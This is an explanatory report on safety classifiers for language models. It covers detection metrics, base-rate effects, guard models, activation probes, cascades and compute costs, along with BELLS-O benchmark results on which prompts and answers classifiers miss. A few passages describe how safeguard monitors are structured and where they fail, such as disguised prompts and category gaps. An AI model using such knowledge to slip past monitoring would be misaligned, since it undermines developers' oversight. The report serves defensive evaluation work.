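# How well safety classifiers detect harmful content in pre-training data, user inputs, fine-tuning data and model outputs

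## Three kinds of harmful data and how detection is measured

A safety classifier is a program that checks whether a piece of text is harmful under a stated policy. It returns a label or a score, and another part of the system acts on the result by blocking a message, deleting a document or passing a conversation to a reviewer. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use safety classifiers to clean the text from which a model first learns, check the examples that customers upload to adapt it, and screen what people type and what the model writes back. The classifiers range from keyword lists to full-sized language models.

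The best published scores for safety classifiers are above 90%. How meaningful such a score is depends on the text being classified, whose definition of harm the classifier applies, and how rare harmful text is where the classifier is deployed.

### Where the text comes from

For convenience, this report groups text by origin: text that the developer collects (pre-training data), text that users supply (prompts and fine-tuning examples) and text that the model writes (outputs). *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of AI practitioners and policy specialists, instead divides the uses of classifiers by timing: "online" while the system is live and "offline" during training and evaluation. That division is based on speed, because a live filter has to keep up with a conversation, while an offline one can be slower and more accurate.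 Grouping by origin is more informative about how much text there is and how serious a mistake would be.

Pre-training data is the text, mostly from the web, from which a model first learns. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or word fragments, and the AI safety course provider BlueDot puts the total for modern models in the trillions. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a modest-sized research experiment that trained models on about 500 billion tokens from 409,935,485 web documents, or roughly 1,200 tokens (perhaps 900 words) per document. Nobody can read that much text, so a classifier scores each document and the developer removes those above a chosen score. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports using this method at Anthropic on text about chemical, biological, radiological and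 nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Less is known about filtering in commercial models. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, calls the companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), though OpenAI has stated that it filtered the pre-training data of its open-weight model for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

When a filter misses a harmful document, the model trains on it. Chen and colleagues point out that existing methods for removing knowledge afterwards struggle to do so completely without impairing other abilities. One missed page probably matters little, but a steady miss rate matters more because the same fact tends to appear on many pages. A false alarm removes a harmless document. This also matters little in a single case, but false alarms are concentrated in certain kinds of text. According to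 *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), blocking pornographic pages also reduces LGBTQ+ text and African American English. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately accepted false alarms. Their stricter filter for biological-weapons knowledge removed 8.42% of the pre-training documents and 9.36% of those in a final training phase, and the model's average on four general benchmarks fell only from 56.05% to 55.53%.

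Prompts are usually much shorter. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 moderation systems, includes a self-harm prompt that is a single sixteen-word question about cold medicine. Prompts can also run to pages when an attacker hides a request in a story or among harmless questions. The number of prompts depends on the service, but each one must be classified before the model replies. The top classifier for prompts in *BELLS-O* took 0.19 seconds per prompt, while nearly all the general chat models tested on the same task took more than half a second.

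When the classifier flags a prompt, the service refuses it. A false alarm therefore turns away someone with a legitimate question, and François and colleagues warn that a stock refusal can do harm in some high-risk situations. A miss matters less here than in pre-training data, because the model may still decline to answer or a second filter may catch the answer.

Fine-tuning data is the smaller set of examples that a developer or customer uses to adapt a trained model. Each example is typically a prompt with the desired answer. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100, although OpenAI is now winding down the service and has closed it to new users. Safety checks usually accept or reject the whole set. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from the GPT-4o period, says that the training job fails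 if the check finds harmful content above a set severity. Microsoft also tests the finished model and withholds it if it gives harmful answers too often. A developer's post in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked* reproduces an OpenAI rejection notice, which cites "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's policies, or an attempt to create outputs that violate them.

Missing harmful data at this stage can put a customised model with weaker safeguards into use, while a false alarm stops a customer's project. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, describes a job that failed because the data contained violent lines, which her organisation needed to build its own classifier. The developer in the OpenAI thread had run every example through the company's public moderation model at a very low threshold. It flagged nothing, but the file was still rejected. Both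 accounts give only the customer's side, but they show how little a customer can do when a check rejects a file as a whole.

Outputs are the model's answers. They tend to be longer than the prompts, and the classifier often reads the two together, since an answer such as "yes, about twice that amount" means nothing alone. A live service needs to check every answer, so speed matters as it does for prompts. When the classifier flags an answer, the service stops it or replaces it with a refusal, so a false alarm withholds useful text that the model has already produced. Harmful text that the classifier misses reaches the user, because there is no later filter.

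### What counts as harmful

Safety classifiers detect breaches of a policy rather than harm itself, and policies differ. BlueDot points out that live filters help to enforce rules but not to choose them. The rules may be a harm taxonomy, which is a list of categories with definitions, or a longer document, such as the "constitution" that Chen and colleagues used to define dangerous CBRN content. Microsoft checks fine-tuning data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. Waibl and colleagues use 11 categories, including cyber attacks, privacy and harmful manipulation. A page of invented medical claims could breach Waibl and colleagues' policy but not Microsoft's. François and colleagues note that without a standard taxonomy, anyone who combines two labelled datasets has to relabel them.

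Three kinds of text cause most of the confusion within a single policy. Some text is offensive in itself, such as abuse or an attack on a group. Some discusses a harmful subject without promoting it, such as a news report on a massacre or a medical article on suicide prevention. Some gives information that would bring a reader closer to doing damage. A text can be of more than one kind, and its vocabulary is a poor indicator of which kinds apply.

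*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, includes a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement contains no slurs or profanity. Two of the three models in the example flagged it, but OLMo-2-7B did not. It is just as easy to flag harmless text by mistake, because a linguist or historian may print a slur in order to discuss it. Dangerous help can be the hardest to detect by tone. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to exclude are written in sober scientific prose, and much of their content is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends.

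*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) sorts web pages into Safe, Topical and Toxic. Topical pages discuss harmful subjects without promoting harm, as in a tutorial on ethical hacking, while Toxic pages promote it, as in a guide to buying drugs on the dark web. In the web collections the paper examined, 2.1–4.1% of pages were Toxic and 3.4–10.6% were Topical, so a filter that reacted to subject alone would mostly delete pages its developers wanted to keep. The Toxic label still combines hateful rants with practical instructions, and a developer worried about weapons may care only about the instructions. The paper's own classifiers had most trouble with pages that report a hateful incident and repeat the hateful words. Similar trouble occurs in live conversations, where a deployed classifier for nuclear-weapons content described in Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards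 for AI* flagged harmless talk about current events.

### The measures

Every measure starts from a set of texts that people, or sometimes a stronger model, have labelled as harmful or harmless. Comparing the classifier's verdicts with those labels gives four counts: true positives (TP, harmful texts it flags), false negatives (FN, harmful texts it misses), false positives (FP, harmless texts it flags) and true negatives (TN, harmless texts it passes).

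The detection rate, also known as recall, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags:

detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags:

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Both rates depend on which harmful and harmless texts are in the set. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) therefore reports separate detection rates for plain harmful prompts and for prompts that disguise their purpose. It also excludes borderline cases from the overall score because people disagree on the right verdict.

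Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Precision and the detection rate are easily confused but can differ widely. O'Brien and colleagues began their filtering with a keyword list that caught 98% of the harmful documents in a labelled set of scientific and other reference texts, at a precision of 58%. When they added ordinary web documents to the set, the list still caught 98%, but its precision fell to 44%. The added documents were hard cases because the list had already flagged them in the web data, but the drop shows that precision depends on the text being filtered as well as the classifier.

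F1 combines precision and the detection rate in one number from 0 to 1. It is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Because F1 contains precision, it too changes with the proportion of harmful texts in the set.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the threshold is the score above which the operator treats a text as harmful. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. Its value is meaningful only for its own classifier. Chen and colleagues chose 0.939 for one filter, and O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105 for another. Choosing a threshold is as much a policy decision as an engineering one. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* set it at "Medium" severity for hateful prompts and answers and let customers change it. A reported pair of rates therefore describes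 a classifier at only one of many possible thresholds.

All of this takes the labels as correct, and people disagree about harm. Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two judges beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters when harm is rare. Suppose two judges each mark 3% of posts as harmful. If they picked those posts at random, they would still agree on about 94% of all posts, because both would mark nearly everything harmless. If they actually agree on 97%, kappa is only 0.48. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two judges labelled posts from the social network Bluesky with a kappa of 0.813, and a third person settled their disagreements. When a classifier disagrees with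 the final label on a post where the judges differed, it is not clearly wrong.

### One classifier, two bodies of text

The columns below show results for a hypothetical classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The first column is for a test set of 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless texts, the same proportions as the prompt set in *BELLS-O*. The second is for a million documents of which 1,000 are harmful, an assumed figure for a narrow and rare kind of harm.

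| | Test set | Million documents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless texts | 300 | 999,000 |
| Harmful texts flagged | 1,045 | 950 |
| Harmful texts missed | 55 | 50 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 3 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 99.7% | 8.7% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

On the test set nearly every flag is right. On the million documents more than nine flags in ten are wrong, although the classifier makes errors at exactly the same rates. The harmless documents are so numerous that 1% of them swamps the harmful ones. If p is the proportion of harmful texts, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

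precision = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

For even half of its flags to be correct at p = 0.1%, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.095%, a tenth of its present rate. Its precision is higher under broader definitions of harm, because they cover more of the data. Mendu and colleagues found that 2.1–4.1% of web pages were Toxic, and at that prevalence its precision would be between 67% and 80%. In the study of Bluesky posts, the judges found 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe, against 83.7% of posts that the network's own moderation had already marked. The same classifier would have a precision of about 72% on the random posts and 99.8% on the marked ones.

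A test set of this size also cannot measure the false-positive rate finely enough to predict precision on the million documents. The top classifier for prompts in *BELLS-O* flagged 94.9% of the harmful prompts and none of the 300 harmless ones. Zero errors in 300 independent trials is consistent with a true rate as high as about 1%. Precision would be 8.7% at that rate, compared with about 90% at a rate of 0.01%. The harmless prompts were also unambiguous by design, so real traffic could well produce more false alarms.

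How much low precision matters depends on how the flags are used. A developer who drops all 10,940 flagged documents loses 1.1% of the collection, far less than O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove. On a live service, the same figures would mean wrongly refusing 9,990 requests to stop 950 harmful ones. In fine-tuning, errors add up across the examples in a file. If a provider rejected any file with a single flagged example, and errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 1% would block 63% of harmless files of 100 examples. A provider that tolerates a few flags per file avoids most of those rejections but admits files in which a few examples are harmful.

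Another remedy is to check flagged texts again. Of the 10,940 flagged documents, 8.7% are harmful, compared with 0.1% of the original set, so a second classifier with the same error rates would be much more precise. It would keep about 902 of the harmful documents and only 100 of the harmless ones, for a precision of 90%. Anthropic used a similar step with its nuclear classifier, reviewing several flagged conversations together, and correctly identified the current-events discussions as harmless. These figures assume that the two classifiers make errors independently. If both react to the same words, they will tend to misclassify the same documents, and precision will improve less.

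## How the classifiers work

The largest safety classifiers have more than a hundred billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They can pick up more of a text's meaning than smaller classifiers, but developers still use the smaller ones because they process far more text for the same money.

### Word lists and word counts

The classifier that needs the least compute is a blocklist. A program compares each word or phrase in a text with a list and flags the text if it finds a match, or enough matches. This takes one lookup per word and no training, and anyone can see why a text was flagged, but the method ignores the context in which a word or phrase appears.

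A bag-of-words classifier learns from labelled documents which words count as evidence for each label and how strongly. fastText, free software that Facebook's researchers released in 2016, is a common choice for web text. It stores a vector (a short list of numbers) for each word, averages the vectors of all the words in a document, and multiplies the average by a set of learned weights to get a score for each label. With vectors of 100 numbers, most of the work is about 100 additions per word, so it runs quickly on an ordinary computer. Averaging combines weak evidence from many words. The word "trigger" is weak evidence alone, but the same document may also contain "barrel" and "recoil", or "pollen" and "allergy". Averaging ignores word order, so "the patient attacked the nurse" and "the nurse attacked the patient" get the same score unless the developer sets fastText to use pairs of neighbouring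 words as well.

### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a language model, usually a small one, that turns a text into vectors instead of generating a continuation. Google's BERT, from 2018, is the best-known example. The encoder recomputes each token's vector several times, using the tokens before and after it, so "shoot" gets a different vector in "shoot photographs" than in "shoot hostages". A final layer converts the result into a score for each label. To build a safety classifier, a developer takes an encoder already trained on general text and fine-tunes it on labelled examples of one or more harms.

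*Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of these classifiers at IBM, with separate ones for explicit hate, implied hate and stigma. The team searched for a smaller design and found one that kept 95% of the accuracy of a standard BERT-like model while running seven times as fast on an ordinary processor and twice as fast on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. The classifiers have around 30 million parameters. IBM used the explicit-hate classifier to filter the pre-training data of its Granite language models.

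The classifiers were trained on a narrow range of mostly short texts, and they did badly on long chatbot answers. They were also overconfident, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten texts with that score are harmful. When IBM tried the implied-hate classifier on an internal service, users found that it often flagged innocent text. Letting it abstain when it was unsure improved its F1 by 3% on the texts it did judge.

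### Guard models and the "yes" token

A guard model is a language model trained to act as a safety classifier for prompts, answers or both. It usually starts as a chat model with billions of parameters, which writes text one token at a time. The *ShieldGemma model card* shows a typical input for Google's guard model: an introduction, the user's prompt, the chatbot's answer if there is one, a written guideline, and a question about whether the text breaks the guideline. The model's reply must start with "Yes" or "No". The guideline for prompts covers harmful content and requests for it, while the guideline for answers covers harmful content that the chatbot generates.

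The operator does not need to wait for a written reply. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The sample code on *shieldgemma-2b*, the page for the smallest ShieldGemma model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, picks out the logits for "Yes" and "No" and converts them to a probability:

p = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

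Suppose the logits are 2 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, p is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. Only the difference between the logits matters, so logits of 12 and 10 would also give 0.88. Equal logits give 0.5, and a "Yes" logit 4 higher than the "No" logit gives 0.98. The operator then compares p with the chosen threshold.

The formula ignores every token except "Yes" and "No", even variants such as lower-case "yes". *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024), which describes a later IBM guard model, corrects for this by adding up the probabilities of all the variants of "Yes" and of "No" among the 20 most likely tokens. If a model gives "Yes" 40%, "yes" 20% and "No" 40%, the simple formula returns 0.5 and the corrected one 0.6, which changes the verdict if the threshold is 0.55.

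### Where the rules are kept

Meta's Llama Guard was an early guard model whose harm taxonomy was largely fixed in training. For *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) collected 13,997 prompts with answers and had specialists label them under six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three quarters of the examples. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", followed by the codes of any categories the text violates, and the probability of the first token serves as the score. There were 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about suicide and self-harm, so the model had far fewer examples to learn from in some categories than in others.

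However, the category descriptions are part of Llama Guard's input, so a developer can replace them without retraining. To make the model respond to the list it was given, Inan and colleagues randomly left out categories during training. When they left out all the categories that a text violated, they changed its label to "safe". For example, a request for illegal drugs counted as safe if the list did not mention drugs. Every training label still came from the original six categories.

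Older classifiers are less flexible because the developer has to retrain them if the policy changes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the classifiers behind the company's public moderation service learn from thousands of labelled examples and never receive the policy itself as input. They learn the rule only indirectly, from what the harmful examples have in common.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes the policy at run time. It comes in versions with roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The developer supplies a written policy and a text to classify, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Developers can change the policy by editing its text. For instance, a video-game forum could write a policy on posts about cheating without collecting any labelled posts. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*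 (2026) introduced ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for this model.

An ordinary chat model can do the same job if it is given the policy and the text, and this report calls such a model a generalist. Models like gpt-oss-safeguard differ in that they receive extra training for the task. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, by rewarding it when its verdicts matched those of human experts.

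Writing out the reasoning takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing in some of its launches. A classifier can also misapply a long policy. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger version received several policies at once and labelled a text correctly under all of them in 46.3% of cases, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose model gpt-5-thinking. The test is strict because one wrong label counts as failure. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a developer with a stable policy and plenty of labelled data may be better off with the older method.

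*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) gives an encoder some of this flexibility by putting a schema in front of the text. The schema lists tasks, such as judging whether a prompt is safe, and the possible labels for each. The 0.3-billion-parameter model processes the schema and the text together to produce a vector for each label that reflects the text, and a small network turns each vector into a raw score. When exactly one label can be right, as with "safe" and "unsafe", the scores are converted into probabilities with the same kind of formula as the "Yes" and "No" logits. When several can apply, as with its 14 harm categories, each score s becomes a separate probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), so a text can have a probability of 0.9 for both violence and hate.

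A developer can choose among the supported tasks and labels by editing the schema. It is less clear how well GLiGuard works with different schemas, and Zaratiana and colleagues leave broader tests to future work. A schema of label names and short descriptions also has less room for exceptions and borderline cases than a written policy.

GLiGuard's main advantage is speed. It computes all its labels in one pass and generates no text. In its developers' own tests, it took 26 milliseconds on a 64-token text, compared with 426 milliseconds for Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model with 8 billion parameters. ShieldGemma's largest version has 27 billion parameters but took only 85 milliseconds, because it output a single token while Qwen3Guard generated a structured reply. Output length can therefore affect a guard model's delay more than the number of parameters does.

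When a classifier produces several labels, the developer also needs a rule for combining them. GLiGuard treats a prompt as unsafe if the safety task labels it unsafe or if any harm category is flagged, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Compared with using the safety task alone, this rule raised F1 from 93.4 to 97.7 on a set of plainly harmful prompts, but lowered it from 73.0 to 69.0 on OpenAI's moderation test set, where it caused more false alarms.

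### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of its text. Activations are the numbers that a language model computes at each of its layers as it processes a token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use linear probes at Anthropic to check conversations for help with CBRN weapons. For token t, the probe computes

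p_t = σ(w · h_t + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here h_t is the list of activations, w holds one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and b, and converts the total to a probability. If the total is 2, the probability is again 0.88, because the "Yes" and "No" formula applies the same function to the difference between two logits.

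The paper estimates that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. The comparison assumes that the chat model is already running and producing the activations. To probe a web page that no model is processing, the developer would also have to run the model. Activations differ from model to model, so a probe trained on one cannot simply be moved to another.

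A probe scores every token, but each training label applies to a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with an innocent greeting, and a probe trained to call every token in it harmful would learn to score greetings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score for harm is highest. They also average the logits over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single token with an unusually high score is unlikely to trigger a flag.

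### Training examples from a list of rules

Every trained classifier needs labelled examples, which are scarce for many harms. Developers can produce them by giving a language model a list of rules and asking it to write texts that break them and texts that do not. The request determines each text's initial label, so a text written to break rule 7 is first labelled as a breach of rule 7. Cunningham and colleagues train their classifiers on synthetic data generated this way from a "constitution" for CBRN weapons.

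Padhi and colleagues began with four broad categories of harm (privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses), split them into 13 subcategories, and split those into specific topics. They then gave two versions of the language model Mixtral each topic, along with its subcategory and a description, and asked for five varied, realistic requests that a chatbot should refuse. This ensures that every topic has some examples, including topics that rarely come up in real conversations.

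The team also needed harmless requests that look harmful, since a classifier trained only on obvious cases could learn to react to alarming words. The same models wrote these requests from ten categories, including figurative language, historical events and words with two meanings. One example in the instructions is a question about how to smash a ball in tennis. Three language models then answered all the requests. For the harmless ones, the team sometimes added an instruction to comply and sometimes an instruction to refuse, which produced both kinds of answer to the same request.

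A generated label can still be wrong, because the model may write a mild request when asked for a harmful one. Padhi and colleagues had people label about 2,000 of the generated pairs. At IBM, Achintalwar and colleagues generated examples of stigma from a list in the psychology literature and labelled them by hand. They also generated new examples to reduce false alarms in their implied-hate classifier. Developers who find a weakness in a classifier can thus generate more training data to address it, but real users may not write the way Mixtral does.

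A language model can also label existing texts instead of writing new ones. Zaratiana and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label a public set of prompts and answers with harm categories. The small classifier then learns to imitate the large model, including its mistakes.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a classifier that takes little compute on every text, and one that takes more only on texts the first cannot clear. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a quick test rejected most candidates and left the doubtful ones for slower tests. In a safety cascade, texts with low scores pass without a second check and those with higher scores go to the second classifier, although some designs could block texts with the very highest scores immediately.

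If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per text, the expensive one c₂, and a share q of texts goes on to the second stage, then

average cost = c₁ + q × c₂

Suppose the first classifier uses 1 unit of compute per text, the second uses 50, and the first passes 5% of texts to the second. The average is then 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5 units per text, 93% less than running the second classifier on every text. If the first passes on 20% of texts, the average rises to 11 units.

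A cascade saves less compute when the first classifier uses a large fraction of what the second uses. In one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The formula gives a total of 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything, and the first stage accounts for more than three quarters of that total. Their later design replaced the first classifier with a probe, which uses almost no extra compute, and passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

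Where harmful texts are rare, the running cost depends mainly on how many harmless ones the first classifier fails to clear.

In a cascade, the second stage cannot catch a harmful text that the first stage missed. If the first classifier catches 98% of harmful texts and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches 93%. Developers therefore set the first threshold low and accept many false alarms at that stage. OpenAI uses small classifiers with a high detection rate to find text about subjects such as biology or self-harm, then uses Safety Reasoner to check that text against a detailed policy. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempts to get around the safeguards rather than particular subjects. Subjects are probably easier to recognise, but a filter for biology will also send harmless text, such as students' homework, to the second stage.

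A system can combine the second classifier's score with the first's instead of relying on the second alone. In Anthropic's later design, the final logit for an escalated exchange is a weighted average of the probe's logit (55%) and the second classifier's (45%). Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other, so the probe adds information that a second similar classifier would not.

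### What developers can afford

Delay limits the choice of classifier for prompts as much as cost does. An encoder, or a guard model that answers with one token, is usually fast enough for a conversation, while a model that writes out its reasoning makes the user wait. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner alongside the conversation to avoid delaying the reply, and can intervene if the model finds something unsafe.

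A system that checks outputs may also need to check an answer repeatedly while the model is writing it. Probes suit this well because the model already computes the activations they read as it writes. But only the company that runs the model can use probes, so a customer who uses the model over the internet needs a separate classifier.

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to screen with almost any classifier. A file of 10,000 examples with 500 tokens each contains 5 million tokens. Cunningham and colleagues use a standard approximation in which a language model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads. At that rate, a classifier with 27 billion parameters could read the file in about 11 minutes on one GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, an assumed but realistic speed. Even a reasoning model is practical, since the customer already expects the training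 job to take a while.

Pre-training data is a different matter. The table applies the same approximation and the same GPU to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

| Classifier | Parameters | Operations per token | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's small encoder | 30 million | 60 million | 17 days |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 0.6 billion | 174 days |
| Llama Guard | 7 billion | 14 billion | 11 years |
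| ShieldGemma, largest version | 27 billion | 54 billion | 43 years |

These rough figures cover only reading the documents, not processing the instructions or writing a reply. A company with a thousand GPUs could still finish the last job in about 16 days, so a large developer could run even a sizeable guard model over a whole corpus if it thought the result was worth the money.

The largest generalist models need even more computation. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as reading, so a judge as large as the model being trained would add about a third to the computation for the training run. It would need more to read the policy alongside each document, unless the system stored that part of the computation, and more again for every token of reasoning. Few developers would use that much computation on a filter. They can instead have a large model label a sample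 of documents and train a small classifier on the labels, or use a cascade. Running the 27-billion-parameter classifier on 5% of the corpus would take about two years on the same single GPU, plus the time for the faster first stage.

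## The case that classifiers recognise harmful prompts and answers well

The most favourable view of safety classifiers is based on their results for prompts and answers. It holds that once a developer has a clear policy and enough examples of what it forbids, detecting plainly harmful text is close to a solved problem, and a guard model can do it for a few dollars per million prompts. This claim covers only text that most readers would immediately recognise as harmful, such as a request for help spying on someone through their home security camera, so its supporters can still accept that attackers disguise their requests and that people disagree about the rules.

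The best independent evidence is *BELLS-O*, a comparison of moderation systems by Waibl and two colleagues, none of whom sells such systems. Independence matters because vendors also publish comparisons. In one by Guardrails AI, the company's own products ranked first in most categories.

### How BELLS-O works

The 33 systems come from 17 developers and include guard models, commercial moderation services and general-purpose models. Waibl and colleagues tested 24 of them on prompts and 23 on answers. They used the other nine only in separate tests of disguised prompts and attempts to hijack a model. The 11 harm categories are CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, harm to minors, harmful manipulation, hate speech, physical harm, privacy, self-harm, sexual content, dishonesty (such as plagiarism and credential fraud) and other illegal activities.

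The prompt set has 100 harmful prompts per category and 300 harmless everyday requests. In most categories, the team wrote 30 prompts, took 40 from existing safety datasets and generated 30 with an uncensored language model. Two authors approved every prompt, accepting harmful ones only if the intent was clear and the prompt threatened an identifiable person, group or institution.

The answer set has 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless pairs of prompts and answers. It leaves out hate speech because most of the hateful prompts are statements, and a chatbot that agrees with a statement adds little new harm. One author checked 200 of the harmful pairs, and the team confirmed all the harmless ones by hand. Nobody checked whether the instructions in the harmful answers would work, since a classifier only has to recognise the kind of help an answer offers. The uncensored model wrote all the answers.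 Its instructions for the harmful ones included "Prioritise harm above relevance," so those answers are extreme examples. A commercial chatbot that breaks its rules may give vaguer or partial help, which could be harder to classify.

Guard models received each text in their usual input format, while every generalist received the same short instruction to label the text as harmful or not. Nearly every system classified both sets five times, with results that barely changed between runs.

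### Which systems did best

The table shows the leading systems and some of the weaker ones. "FPR" is the false-positive rate. The times are for one text at a time and include network delay only for systems that run on a provider's servers.

| System | Kind | Prompts: detection | Prompts: FPR | Prompts: time | Answers: detection | Answers: FPR | Answers: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s |
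| gpt-oss-120b | Generalist | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Guard model | 93.1% | 0.3% | 0.19 s | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.21 s |
| ministral-3b | Generalist | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard model | 92.9% | 0.3% | 0.17 s | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | Guard model | 92.7% | 0.7% | 0.19 s | 92.8% | 0.7% | 0.05 s |
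| GPT-5.2 | Generalist | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | Moderation service | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s | 69.9% | 0.7% | 0.32 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | 82.3% | 2.7% | 0.32 s |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Guard model | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.04 s |

Ten of the 24 systems caught more than 90% of the harmful prompts, and none of those ten flagged more than 1.7% of the harmless ones. Eighteen of 23 systems caught more than 90% of the harmful answers. Ministral-3b, a small general model from the French company Mistral, had the highest detection rate on answers, but it also flagged about 21 of the 300 harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, caught almost as many harmful answers and flagged no harmless ones, so it is the better choice for most purposes.

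The differences among the leading systems are small enough to be due to chance. To compare two systems, Waibl and colleagues counted the harmful texts that one caught and the other missed. On prompts, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 40 that gpt-oss-120b missed, and missed 23 that gpt-oss-120b caught. That difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. On answers, the top five systems did not differ significantly.

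The same counts suggest that a service could catch more harmful prompts by using two classifiers. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B missed 56 of the 1,100 harmful prompts. If gpt-oss-120b also checked every prompt, and the service blocked anything that either classifier flagged, 33 would get through and detection would rise to 97.0%. The false-positive rate would be about 0.3% at most. The two classifiers have different weaknesses, so existing models can catch at least some of the harmful prompts that a single classifier misses.

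### What the classifiers missed

Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught every CBRN and sexual prompt, and 99 of the 100 cyber prompts. Of the 56 prompts it missed, 27 involved hate speech or dishonesty. On average, the 24 systems detected 90.5% of CBRN prompts but only 65.7% of dishonesty prompts, which include a question about how to steal a colleague's ideas. Many operators would want a chatbot to refuse CBRN requests, but they might reasonably disagree about whether it should refuse the dishonesty ones.

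Some of the low scores in the table may therefore reflect a narrower policy instead of poor recognition. The clearest case is Microsoft's text filter, which looks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. In a single run, it caught 52.9% of harmful prompts overall, including 90% of those about hate speech, 93% of the sexual ones and 90% of those about self-harm, but only 13% of those about privacy and 7% of those about cyber attacks. For an operator who cares mainly about hate speech, sexual content and self-harm, the filter would work much better than the overall score suggests. A narrower policy does not explain every weak result. ShieldGemma-2B caught only 36% of the self-harm prompts, and any general safety policy is likely to cover self-harm.

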